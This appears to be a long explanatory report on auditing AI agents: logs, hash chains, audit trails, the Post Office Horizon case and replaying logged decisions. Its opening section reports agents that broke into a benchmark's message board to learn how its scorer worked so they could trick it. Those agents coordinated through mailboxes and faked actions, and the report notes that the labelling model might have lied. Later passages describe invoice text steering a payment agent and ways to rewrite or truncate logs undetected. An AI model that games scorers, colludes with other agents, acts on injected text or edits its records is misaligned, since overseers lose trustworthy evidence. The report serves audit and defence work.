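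Working out who did what depended on having the right transcripts. OpenAI first shared about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only 3 of those 15 to their author. OpenAI later traced 6. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. An AI model searching the transcripts traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and probably identified the agent behind another 6. The rows of the report's table add up to 101, so one of the smaller counts must be off by one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

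The transcripts also helped the investigators tell whether an agent had copied another or had only acted later. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning described the board as too crowded and proposed mailboxes as a new convention. The timestamps alone would have suggested copying. Later, a different agent clearly did copy the idea. It inspected an existing mailbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention", and made its own.

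The reconstructed timeline also shows that many agents, including all eleven of the most important coordinators, had stopped by early on 12 July. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, so the lockout didn't stop those agents, although it might seem to have. The investigators think some outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know why.

They were less certain about the motive. The Decoder, describing OpenAI's early account, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. At least 86 agents had both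 motives, so these counts can't show which mattered more. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%.

The agents' beliefs support this reading. Many were confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to search for a proper solution. They also thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an investigator who knew how the scorer worked but saw only the agents' actions would have had little reason to suspect this motive.

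Still, the percentages are less reliable than they look. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the labels, was also one of the two models behind the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. Even correct labels would describe only the reasons the agents wrote down. Some agents also faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

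### Recorder data and witnesses

After a robot accident in someone's home, an investigator may have both a recorder's data and witness accounts. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, designed a mock accident to study how investigators would use both, with an early version of the ethical black box as the recorder. The paper presents a plan without results, so it doesn't show whether witness accounts fill the gaps in the recorder's data.

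In the scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor of her flat while her care robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help but didn't, and her bruises suggest that it ran into her legs. An actor plays the woman. The neighbour and a paramedic are volunteers who know they are in a role play but don't know that there will be an accident, and each writes a statement afterwards. An outside team with experts in accident investigation, robotics and care then gets the statements and the recorder's data from before, during and just after the accident. The team has one day to work out what happened and why, while the researchers film it.

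The statements could cover details a recorder may miss, such as how the woman was lying or what she said. Winkle and colleagues also wanted to use the statements to learn what people expect of a social robot. But both witnesses arrive after the fall. If the woman can't remember it, only the data could show whether the robot knocked her over or bumped into her after she had fallen.

Timestamps from separate devices may not show which event happened first. Suppose a motion sensor in a flat records a fall at 15:20:04 and a robot records a bump at 15:20:05. If each device has its own clock, accurate to within a second, the bump may have come first.

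## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

An accurate timestamp is of little use if somebody edits the entry afterwards. An employee who approved a fraudulent payment has a motive to change "Known supplier" to "Invoice checked", or to delete the approval. Software can also lose entries or store wrong ones without anybody meaning harm. To rely on a log, an investigator needs it to be unaltered, complete and true, and a log can have any of these properties without the others:

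| Property | How the purchasing log could lack it | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | An employee changes the reason for the override | A hash chain |
| Complete | The program loses the entry for the hold | A bank statement with a payment over the limit and no matching hold in the log |
| True | The log gives the invoice total as 12,400 euros, but the invoice is for 1,240 | The invoice |

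A hash chain, a common way to protect a log, helps only to keep existing entries unaltered. It can't supply an entry that the software never wrote, such as one for a conflict the software didn't detect, and it protects false entries as well as true ones.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

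In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is entry number *i*, *h*(*i*) is its hash, and *H* is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value as *h*(0).

Suppose the purchasing log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

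| *i* | Entry | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:07, rule held a payment of 12,400 EUR | 9f2c |
| 2 | 14:03:11, employee overrode the hold, "Known supplier" | 41ab |
| 3 | 14:03:12, program sent the payment | c7d0 |

The employee later changes the reason in entry 2 to "Invoice checked". An auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning. The first is still 9f2c, but the second comes out as e853 instead of 41ab, so the auditor knows that something at entry 2 has changed.

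The employee could replace the stored 41ab with e853. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 fails, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash and now comes out as 06b9 instead of c7d0. If the employee also replaces c7d0 with 06b9, all three entries pass. The hash function is public, so anyone who can edit the log can do this, and a laptop can recalculate a million hashes in seconds.

But the rewritten chain ends in 06b9, and the original ended in c7d0. An auditor who wrote down c7d0 before the change can see that somebody has rewritten the log. If that short code is stored where the employee can't reach it, it's enough to detect changes to any entry up to that point.

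### Cutting off the end

Deleting only entry 2 breaks the chain, because the program calculated c7d0 from 41ab, which is now missing. Deleting both entries 2 and 3 leaves a single entry with a correct hash. A reader would conclude that the rule held the payment and that nobody lifted the hold. Again, the auditor can detect the deletion only with a copy of c7d0 from elsewhere.

How often the program sends out its latest hash therefore matters. If it does so on the hour, somebody could delete the entries from 14:03 at any time before 15:00, and no outside copy would reveal it.

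Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, describe software that filters what an AI assistant can see on a user's shared screen and records its decisions in a hash chain. Their check detects edited or reordered entries, but they acknowledge that it accepts a log with its end cut off, and even an empty one. The program keeps the log only in memory, so a crash could erase everything without the check detecting the loss. They don't claim any protection against an attacker who controls the machine.

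### Keys, signatures and trees

A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite the chain. The program signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee can still recalculate the hashes but can't sign them without the private key. But the program needs this key to sign new hashes, so an intruder who takes over the machine may get the key too.

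Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, set out an early solution to this problem. Their logging machine starts with a secret key and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to add a code to the first entry, calculates a new key from the old one with a hash function, and destroys the old one:

*A*(*i* + 1) = *H*(*A*(*i*))

An intruder who breaks in just before the machine writes entry 58 finds key 58. The intruder can forge entries from then on, but can't calculate keys 1 to 57 from it, so any change to those entries would show. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code. The method also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read the earlier ones.

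Suppose the intruder deletes entries 50 to 57. Key 50 no longer exists on the machine, so the intruder can't continue the log from that point and has to leave it ending at entry 49. The trusted machine would detect the deletion only if it expected more entries.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes checking a single entry less work. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, an auditor who has the root can check entry 3 with three other hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. With a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. In a hash chain, the auditor would also need every later entry. A company can therefore use a Merkle tree to prove that a disputed payment is in the log without showing the auditor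 all the others. An auditor who kept an earlier root can also check, with a similarly small number of hashes, that the present log still begins with the same entries.

### A trail of versions and approvals

Even a well-protected interrupt log may not show who set the rule it refers to. If the payment limit rose from 10,000 to 20,000 euros in May, the June log will have fewer holds, and an auditor will want to know who approved the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail for answering this kind of question, covering a language model's life cycle from training data through testing and release to later changes and incidents.

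Software writes the technical entries in the trail, such as the start of a training run or a change to the model's instructions. People write the entries for approvals, waivers of a normal requirement, and formal statements, for example about licences. Each of these includes a reason and the model or release it applies to. In one scenario Ojewale and colleagues describe, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would let the bank look up which version the customer had used, what instructions it had, and who had approved it. The researchers acknowledge that the trail doesn't explain causes, so the bank would still have to investigate why the chatbot gave that advice.

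The trail is append-only, meaning the software adds entries at the end and never changes old ones. The paper's demonstration program writes to an ordinary text file, which anyone with access could still edit, so it uses a hash chain to make edits detectable. For stronger protection, the paper suggests using a database whose settings prevent changes to stored entries, or registering the file with an outside timestamping service.

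They also write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has shortened the trail. This is true only if the auditor can compare the result with a hash held elsewhere. The demonstration program checks the file without such a hash, so, like the check in PerceptFence, it would accept a file that has lost its last entries.

To protect privacy, the trail can store a hash of a customer's question instead of the text. The hash can be used to check whether a question the bank later produces is the original, but not to recover the text if the bank has lost it.

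### Entries that never reach the log

None of these methods help if the software loses an entry before storing it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how often this happened in a system that divides control of an AI agent among four parts. One proposes actions, another checks them against rules, a third carries them out, and a fourth reviews the ledger, which is the system's log. In the main tests, the ledger had a complete set of records for every action. Those tests ran one action at a time. When several writers added to the ledger at once, many of the entries disappeared:

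| Writers at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Such losses can occur when two programs find the end of a file at the same moment and one overwrites the other's entry. Twelve lines were also incomplete or garbled, and the software that read the ledger skipped them without a warning. A hash chain might not have revealed the overwritten entries, because the next program to write links its entry to whatever is in the file.

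Jing's remedy was a lock that lets only one writer add an entry at a time and requires each entry to be on disk before the next is added. With the lock, the ledger lost no entries in tests with one, two, four and eight writers, each run five times, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The ledger also has to be fast to read, because the system consults it before acting, for example to check whether an employee's approval is genuine and unused. A lost entry could therefore let an agent use the same approval twice. At first, the software searched the whole ledger for each record. Jing then made it search from the newest entry backwards, with these results for a ledger of 50,000 lines:

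| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A new approval | 164 milliseconds | 0.8 milliseconds |
| The oldest record | 676 milliseconds | 228 milliseconds |

A system that handles 300 actions a day and writes four entries for each would reach 50,000 lines in about six weeks. An attacker could still slow the system down by repeatedly requesting old records. All these figures come from one author and one Windows computer, and other systems may lose more or fewer entries. But a developer who tested only one action at a time would not have found the losses.

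### Measuring what is missing

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that the record of an AI agent has to meet before an auditor can reach a sound verdict. The examples here are invented:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Gap in a purchasing log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The entry for a payment omits the account number |
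| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | No field gives the approver's rank |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the payment program but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Any database user can edit an entry |

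The third condition allows the verdict "undecidable" as well as "comply" and "violate". Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for payments over 10,000 euros. If the log never records the approver's rank, an auditor can't tell whether anyone broke this rule, even if the log has a million entries.

For the fifth condition, they define four levels of protection: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. If a company signs a two-year-old log today, the signature can reveal any later changes, but not edits made before the signing.

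Two of the measures concern missing phases, such as a retry or an approval. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases recorded, and gap burden is the total length of the missing ones. Suppose the purchasing agent reads an invoice (6 steps), proposes a payment that a rule blocks (2), prepares a changed proposal (4), gets approval (1) and pays (1). If the log contains only the first and last phases, coverage is 2/5, or 40%, and the gap burden is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 steps. The auditor would see an ordinary payment and not know that the agent had changed its proposal after a rule blocked it.

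Both measures require a list of the phases that actually took place. A developer running a test has this list, but an auditor with only the log does not. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage alone can't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the software failed to record. They suggest logging the start and end of each phase separately. "Approval started" without "Approval ended" would reveal a gap, but a phase with both entries missing would still go unnoticed. The paper doesn't report values of either measure for any real system.

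It reports three experiments, all with the group's own tools. In the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and flagged 617 possible security weaknesses. Almost two thirds were functions that accept a language model's input without checking it. This is at best indirect evidence about logging. The count may also be inflated, because when the group scanned another agent platform with a later version of the program, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

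The second experiment is the most useful for someone designing an interrupt log. A program called Aegis checks every action before an agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond, so delay is a poor reason to leave out signatures. Aegis reliably records only the immediate caller, however, not the whole chain of agents behind a request.

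The third experiment tested a way to recover lost information. Each agent's choice of words carried a hidden statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right keys could use to identify which agent wrote what. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, the score fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with about 4% or less for other methods. That result is hard to interpret, because random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time if each attribution counted equally. The method can't recover an action that left no text behind, so it can't replace a log entry.

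### The Post Office's Horizon records

The British Post Office relied on incorrect records to prosecute subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of its local branches, for cash shortfalls. Its Horizon software kept the branches' accounts and showed a shortfall when a branch had less cash than the software calculated. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

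Suppose a customer pays in 500 pounds and a fault makes the software record the payment twice. The record now shows 1,000 pounds, but the branch has only 500, so there appears to be a shortfall. Both entries have a time, a type and an amount, and if the software had put them in a signed hash chain, every signature and hash would be correct. The cash count contradicts the record, but a court that trusts the software will conclude that somebody took the money.

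English law encouraged that conclusion. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. The rationale was that operators usually caused computer errors and would notice most of them. Horizon, however, had faults that subpostmasters couldn't see. The Post Office knew about such faults but didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted, who therefore lacked the evidence to challenge the presumption.

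A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office and won in the High Court (*Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, 2019). Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects. Green, Donnelly and colleagues, who had represented the subpostmasters, stressed in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) how much had depended on careful evidence from experts and other witnesses. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions that still stood.

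The rule of evidence has been slower to change. In January 2025 the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* conceded that the scandal showed the presumption was flawed, but blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could delay cases, and that no new rule would stop a party from misleading a court. These are fair points, but the old rule, section 69, would at least have made the Post Office, which had the fault reports, responsible for showing that Horizon worked. A prosecutor might still have satisfied section 69 with an untested assurance from a supplier.

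The presumption was still in force after August 2025, when Solicitors Journal called for urgent reform. One option the Ministry of Justice raised is to treat software-generated records differently from ordinary digital evidence such as text messages. Interrupt log entries would probably count as software-generated, and a company that relied on them in a criminal case might then have to show that its software was working.

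## What can be settled from the record alone

Even if every entry in the purchasing log is true and none is missing or altered, an auditor may be unable to answer a question from it because the log leaves out what the answer depends on. A short formal argument shows which questions a log can settle.

### Two histories, one record

Logging works like a function *L*. It takes a history *h*, which is everything that happened, and returns the record *L*(*h*), which is what the software wrote down. The auditor has only the record and wants the answer to a question *Q*. The record can settle the question only if this holds for every pair of possible histories:

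if *L*(*h*₁) = *L*(*h*₂), then *Q*(*h*₁) = *Q*(*h*₂)

A question can be settled from the record alone only if any two histories that leave the same record have the same answer to it. Otherwise, any way of reading the record gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

Here are two possible runs of the purchasing agent:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 12,400 EUR | 12,400 EUR, with the line "Overdue, pay today" |
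| Cause of the agent's proposal | The supplier's name | The line in the invoice |
| Log | Hold at 14:03:07, override at 14:03:11 | Hold at 14:03:07, override at 14:03:11 |

A reader can tell from the log that the limit stopped the payment, because it did so in both runs, but not whether text in the invoice caused the proposal. A company would want to know that, since a fraudster could write such text too. Adding a hash chain or thousands more entries with the same fields wouldn't help. The log needs a field that differs between the two runs, such as the text of the invoice.

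That field may not be enough to distinguish other pairs of histories. Suppose the company updates the agent, and the new version ignores the line and goes by the supplier's name. The old and new versions could then receive the same invoice and leave the same record, unless the log also includes the version. A designer can test a proposed set of fields by looking for two different histories that would leave the same record.

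Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the answer. If the log stores only a hash of the invoice, runs A and B still leave different records, but the auditor can read the line only if someone kept the invoice.

A log can settle a question in some cases but not in others. If an employee approves a ten-page invoice four seconds after the hold, the auditor can conclude that the employee didn't read it in that time. If the approval takes ten minutes, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the employee read the invoice. A record can also make an answer likely without settling the question. Civil courts usually decide on the balance of probabilities and hear other evidence, so a party may be able to prove something that the log leaves open.

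### What four legal questions need

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* applies this argument to yes-or-no questions about particular events. It excludes questions about general properties, such as whether a system is fair. Its starting point is the bare action log described earlier, which records only what the agent did, when, and whether the software allowed it. The paper identifies the smallest addition that would settle each of four questions:

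| Question | Why a bare action log fails | Smallest addition |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation's control? | It shows that the agent sent something, but not what kind of data or across what kind of boundary | The type of data and the type of channel |
| Could a person have intervened? | It shows the action, but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it | Who had authority at that moment, and how long they had |
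| Did an information barrier hold? | It shows that one agent read a file and another sent a message, but not whether the message drew on the file | A link from the file to the message, and the side of the barrier each was on |
| Was the agent's delegated authority valid? | It shows that the agent used the authority, but not whether somebody had withdrawn it | When the authority began and ended, and what it covered |

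The paper concludes from these cases that, in general, a record can answer such a question only if it contains a type, which puts the event in the right legal category, and a relation, such as the link from the file to the message. The paper claims only that both are necessary, and a record that has both can still be false or incomplete.

The proof is weak because a reader can sometimes infer information that the log lacks. For each question, the paper states that the answer depends on information missing from the bare log, and concludes that the question can't be answered from the log. But if every file the agent can open is protected, and its only channel leads outside the company, then a reader can tell from "agent sent a file" that protected data left the company, with no extra field.

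A full proof that the log can't settle these questions would give, for each one, two histories with the same log but different answers. This is easy for the question about protected data. The entry "14:05, agent sent a file, allowed" would appear whether the agent sent a customer list to a stranger or the canteen menu to a colleague.

Whether the agent had authority is harder to settle from the record alone. Suppose a manager withdrew the agent's authority at 14:04 and the agent paid a supplier at 14:05. If the software always checks current authority, it would have blocked the payment, so a log entry of "allowed" is enough to show that the authority was valid. The bare log is insufficient only if the software can allow a payment by mistake, for example because it uses a list of authorisations copied that morning. This is a realistic assumption, but the paper doesn't state it.

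The criterion also requires both a type and a relation for every question, which is more than the paper's own table requires. In the table, the smallest addition for protected data consists only of types, and the smallest additions for intervention and authority consist only of relations. A more defensible version would require whichever of the two the question depends on.

The information barrier needs both, and it's the case where ordinary logs are weakest. In the paper's example, one AI agent may read confidential documents about a deal and another may write to a trading desk. Each action passes its own check, as with a payment split in two to stay under the limit. Neither agent's entry contains the link that would show whether information passed between them. Somebody has to be responsible for recording that link, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*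 (2026) gives the job of keeping trails coherent across agents to whoever operates the software that coordinates them. The link can still break, for example if a summary drops its sources or an employee reads one screen and types into another.

The paper also describes a planned experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the four questions for the same cases. One panel would get the bare log, another the log with links between data, and the third a record with both links and legal types. The experts could also answer "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the fullest record, the criterion would be false or trivial for these cases. The paper reports no results yet.

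### Recording the permission before the action

Many logs record only effects, such as "Refund of 300 EUR sent". Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, lists four histories that could lie behind an entry like this:

- A policy explicitly allowed the refund.
- No policy covered it, or the policy was too permissive.
- The software referred it to a person, who approved it.
- The check failed and the refund went through anyway.

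A company would respond differently to each of the four cases. It might write a new policy if none applied, talk to the employee who approved the refund, or repair the check. But the entry is the same in all four. Fatmi's formal version of this same-record argument is that no function can recover the decision from logs of effects alone.

Faramesh, the control layer for AI agents, therefore records its decision before the agent acts. The record contains the time, the policy version, and hashes of the proposed action and the relevant system state. A sequence number and the previous record's hash fix its place in the log. The program that carries out the refund must refuse to do so without a matching permission.

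The four histories show that the log has to include the decision, but not that the software has to record it before sending the refund, since it could record both afterwards. The order still matters because a program that sends the refund and then crashes leaves no log entry for the payment. If it crashes after recording the permission but before sending the refund, the company can discover the missing refund from its bank statement. The policy may also change between the refund and a late entry, which could then name the wrong version of the policy.

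Faramesh's log doesn't record the effects of actions, so it shows that the software permitted a refund but not whether the customer received it. It may not show the amount either, because it only has to contain a hash of the action.

Another gap arises because Faramesh converts every proposal into a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same action get the same decision. In one of Fatmi's examples, a customer notice and a bulk marketing email may reach the email program as identical commands, which would look the same in a log. Faramesh can distinguish them only if they differ in a field that the standard form keeps, such as the context. Fatmi, who created Faramesh and argues strongly for it, acknowledges that it can't recover a purpose the agent never specified.

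### Which fields matter most

Each format that Solozobov surveyed records what its designers needed. W3C PROV-DM, a standard for describing where data came from, can link a message to the file it drew on, but it doesn't record human overrides. Open Policy Agent's log doesn't record human overrides or what a machine-learning model contributed.

Solozobov's own schema requires ten fields in every record:

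- the version of the schema
- an identifier for the decision
- the type of decision
- whether rules, a model, a person or a mixture made it
- the output
- whether a person overrode it
- the time
- a sequence number
- the hash-chain data
- the level of detail of the record

These fields do little to explain a decision, because they don't include its inputs or the rule that applied. If one payment was held under a limit of 10,000 euros and another under a limit of 5,000, their records might not show the difference. The schema adds inputs and rules at its two higher levels of detail, which Solozobov intends for riskier decisions. An auditor can tell from the level-of-detail field that the software left the inputs out on purpose and didn't lose them.

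The rules on overrides are stricter and suit an interrupt log well. At every level of detail, the record of an override must state the software's decision, the person's decision, who overrode the software, when and why. An optional field gives the time between the software's output and the override. In the purchasing log, these fields would add the employee's identity and the four seconds.

Solozobov estimates that a record takes 200 to 500 bytes at the lowest level and 5 to 20 kilobytes at the highest. A company that makes a million decisions a day would store up to half a gigabyte daily at the lowest level and up to 20 gigabytes at the highest. Writing the larger records could slow down a very fast system. But conflict events are usually a small share of all decisions, so most companies could keep full records of those.

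A log can also mention every action but give too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues measure separately whether the relevant actions appear in the log and whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct what happened. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query itself and the data it returned, the action counts as covered, but nobody can reconstruct it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that an approval has to be tied to the exact details of the action. Suppose an employee approves a payment and the agent then changes the account number. If the approval names only the supplier and the amount, a reader can't tell from it which account the employee approved.

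The paper also requires auditors to set the policy, scope, records and decision rule before they check a claim, which stops them from choosing only questions that the record happens to answer. Like Nian and colleagues, it allows the answer "undecidable". It proposes a test, which nobody has yet run, in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete some fields or entries, and count how often the method correctly answers "undecidable".

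### Rejected alternatives

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compared two kinds of record by the questions a reader can answer from them. Brain API is a prototype that takes a goal and a list of services that might achieve it. It rejects the services that break a policy, ranks the others and picks the best. Its decision record lists the candidates and gives a reason for each rejection. The other kind of record, an admission log, comes from a checker that receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it.

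| Auditor's question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which service handled it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an alternative available that complied with policy? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

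The decision record contained answers to an average of 6.0 of the six questions, and the admission log to 2.0. These averages follow from the fields in each format, so testing more decisions would hardly change them. Chernov also built Brain API and chose the questions. Three of the four questions that couldn't be answered from the admission log concern a choice among several services, which its checker never had to make.

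Other questions would have lowered Brain API's score. The prototype stores an identifier for the user's request but not its details, so "What exactly did the user ask for?" would have got a "No". It records nothing about the circumstances of the decision, such as system load. It records a policy's version only in the text of a violation, so if every candidate passed a policy, its version may be missing from the record.

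To answer the last question in the table, Chernov took the recorded candidates, removed those marked as rejected and picked the highest-ranked one left. The result matched the actual decision in all 10 cases. The method doesn't check the recorded ranks or policy results, so the match shows only that each choice was consistent with them. Chernov's conclusion that an auditor can verify a decision without the policies or the original inputs is therefore too strong.

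Another of Chernov's tests shows why this matters. The prototype's policy check at first agreed with only 37 of 42 published verdicts, because it mishandled exemptions. A record with one of the five wrong verdicts would still have passed the re-derivation, since the method would have reused the wrong verdict. (After a correction, the check agreed with all 42.)

A list of rejected alternatives can settle questions that a record of the chosen action can't. Suppose an automated purchasing agent orders parts for 12,400 euros when another supplier had offered them for 9,800. If the log shows only the order, the company can't tell from it whether the agent considered the cheaper offer. If the log lists that offer as rejected because of a late delivery date, the company can check the date.

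A log of rejected alternatives can also reveal a conflict between two rules. In an example from Chernov, one policy keeps European personal data in two European data centres. Another requires a highly trusted service for sensitive financial data, and the only such service is in the United States. If a file contains both kinds of data, the system rejects every service. If the log recorded only "No service available", a reader could mistake the conflict for an outage. A log of rejected alternatives would show that the European services failed the trust rule and the American one failed the location rule. The company would then know it has to change one of the rules or find a trusted service in Europe.

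The list contains only what the software considered. A cheap supplier missing from the company's database would not appear on it. A language model that writes the list may also include options that played no part in the decision, just as its written reasons can misstate how it decided. Chernov's tests avoided this problem by taking the candidates from a published set of examples.

### Where extra fields stop helping

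The added fields work for rules, authority and the movement of data because ordinary software handles these in explicit steps, which it can copy into a log. A neural network has no list of rules to copy, so Solozobov's schema can record its inputs, model version, output and confidence score, but not how the model turned the inputs into the output. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* also excludes what happens inside a model.

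In the purchasing example, the company could log the full invoice, the supplier's name, the agent's version, its authority to pay and every offer it rejected. An auditor could then tell which version of the agent handled the invoice, but not that the old version acted on the line "Overdue, pay today" and the new one ignored it. Even if the company stored every number the network computed, the auditor would have no reliable general way to find the cause in that enormous file. To find out whether the line mattered, the auditor would have to remove it from the invoice and run each version again.

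## Re-running a logged decision

An entry in an interrupt log identifies a decision to re-run and the moment to start from. In the purchasing example, the hold at 14:03:07 points to a proposal that an investigator may want to explain. To test whether the line "Overdue, pay today" led to that proposal, the investigator first has to restore the input the agent had at the time. A single re-run isn't enough, because a language model's output can vary between runs.

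### What a replay needs

To replay the agent's decision, the company would have to keep more than the log:

| What to keep | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model | Instructions, invoice, emails and the agent's earlier steps, in order |
| Retrieved documents | The supplier's record as it stood at 14:03 |
| Tools and their results | The programs the agent could call, and what they returned |
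| Model version | The exact version, since an update may change the decision |
| Settings | The temperature, which sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws |
| Files and memory | Notes the agent had saved from earlier invoices |

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes research software that records, for every run, both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may put a new version behind an old name, so matching names don't guarantee the same model. OpenAI exposes a "system fingerprint" to help customers track such changes.

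Tool calls also complicate a re-run. If the agent queries the live supplier database again, the account number may have changed, and if it calls the live payment program, it may pay the supplier twice. The investigator can return the stored results instead, but the agent may make a new call that has no stored result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires a rule for unmatched calls. One option is to have a language model simulate the missing result, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* suggests for live services.

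Some systems get an identical replay without calling the model. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash of the whole request and returns it when the same request recurs. A company could use this to check that its payment program still holds the 12,400-euro payment. To find out why the agent proposed the payment, the company would have to alter the invoice and run the model again, because no stored response would match the changed request. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for AI agents, treats a re-run of a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

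### Why the same input can give a different output

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

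Re-running a logged decision can produce different text because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. A server handles requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a calculation. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. Storing the seed doesn't help, because no random draw is involved.

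Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program for running language models. A company that rents its model from a provider can use such a mode only if the provider offers it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the variation in answers as a problem in production.

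Eighty different texts can still contain the same decision, so an investigator should compare the supplier, the account and the amount, and ignore the wording. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding effects matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A clear-cut payment decision will therefore probably come out the same every time, but a borderline one may not.

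### Changing one input

Suppose the company runs the agent 100 times on the logged invoice and 100 times on each of four altered versions. The results are invented:

| Version of the invoice | Runs in which the agent proposes to pay today |
|---|---|
| As logged | 92 |
| "Overdue, pay today" removed | 34 |
| "Overdue, pay today" replaced by "Thank you for your order" | 36 |
| Another approved supplier's name | 90 |
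| Total of 9,000 euros instead of 12,400 | 93 |

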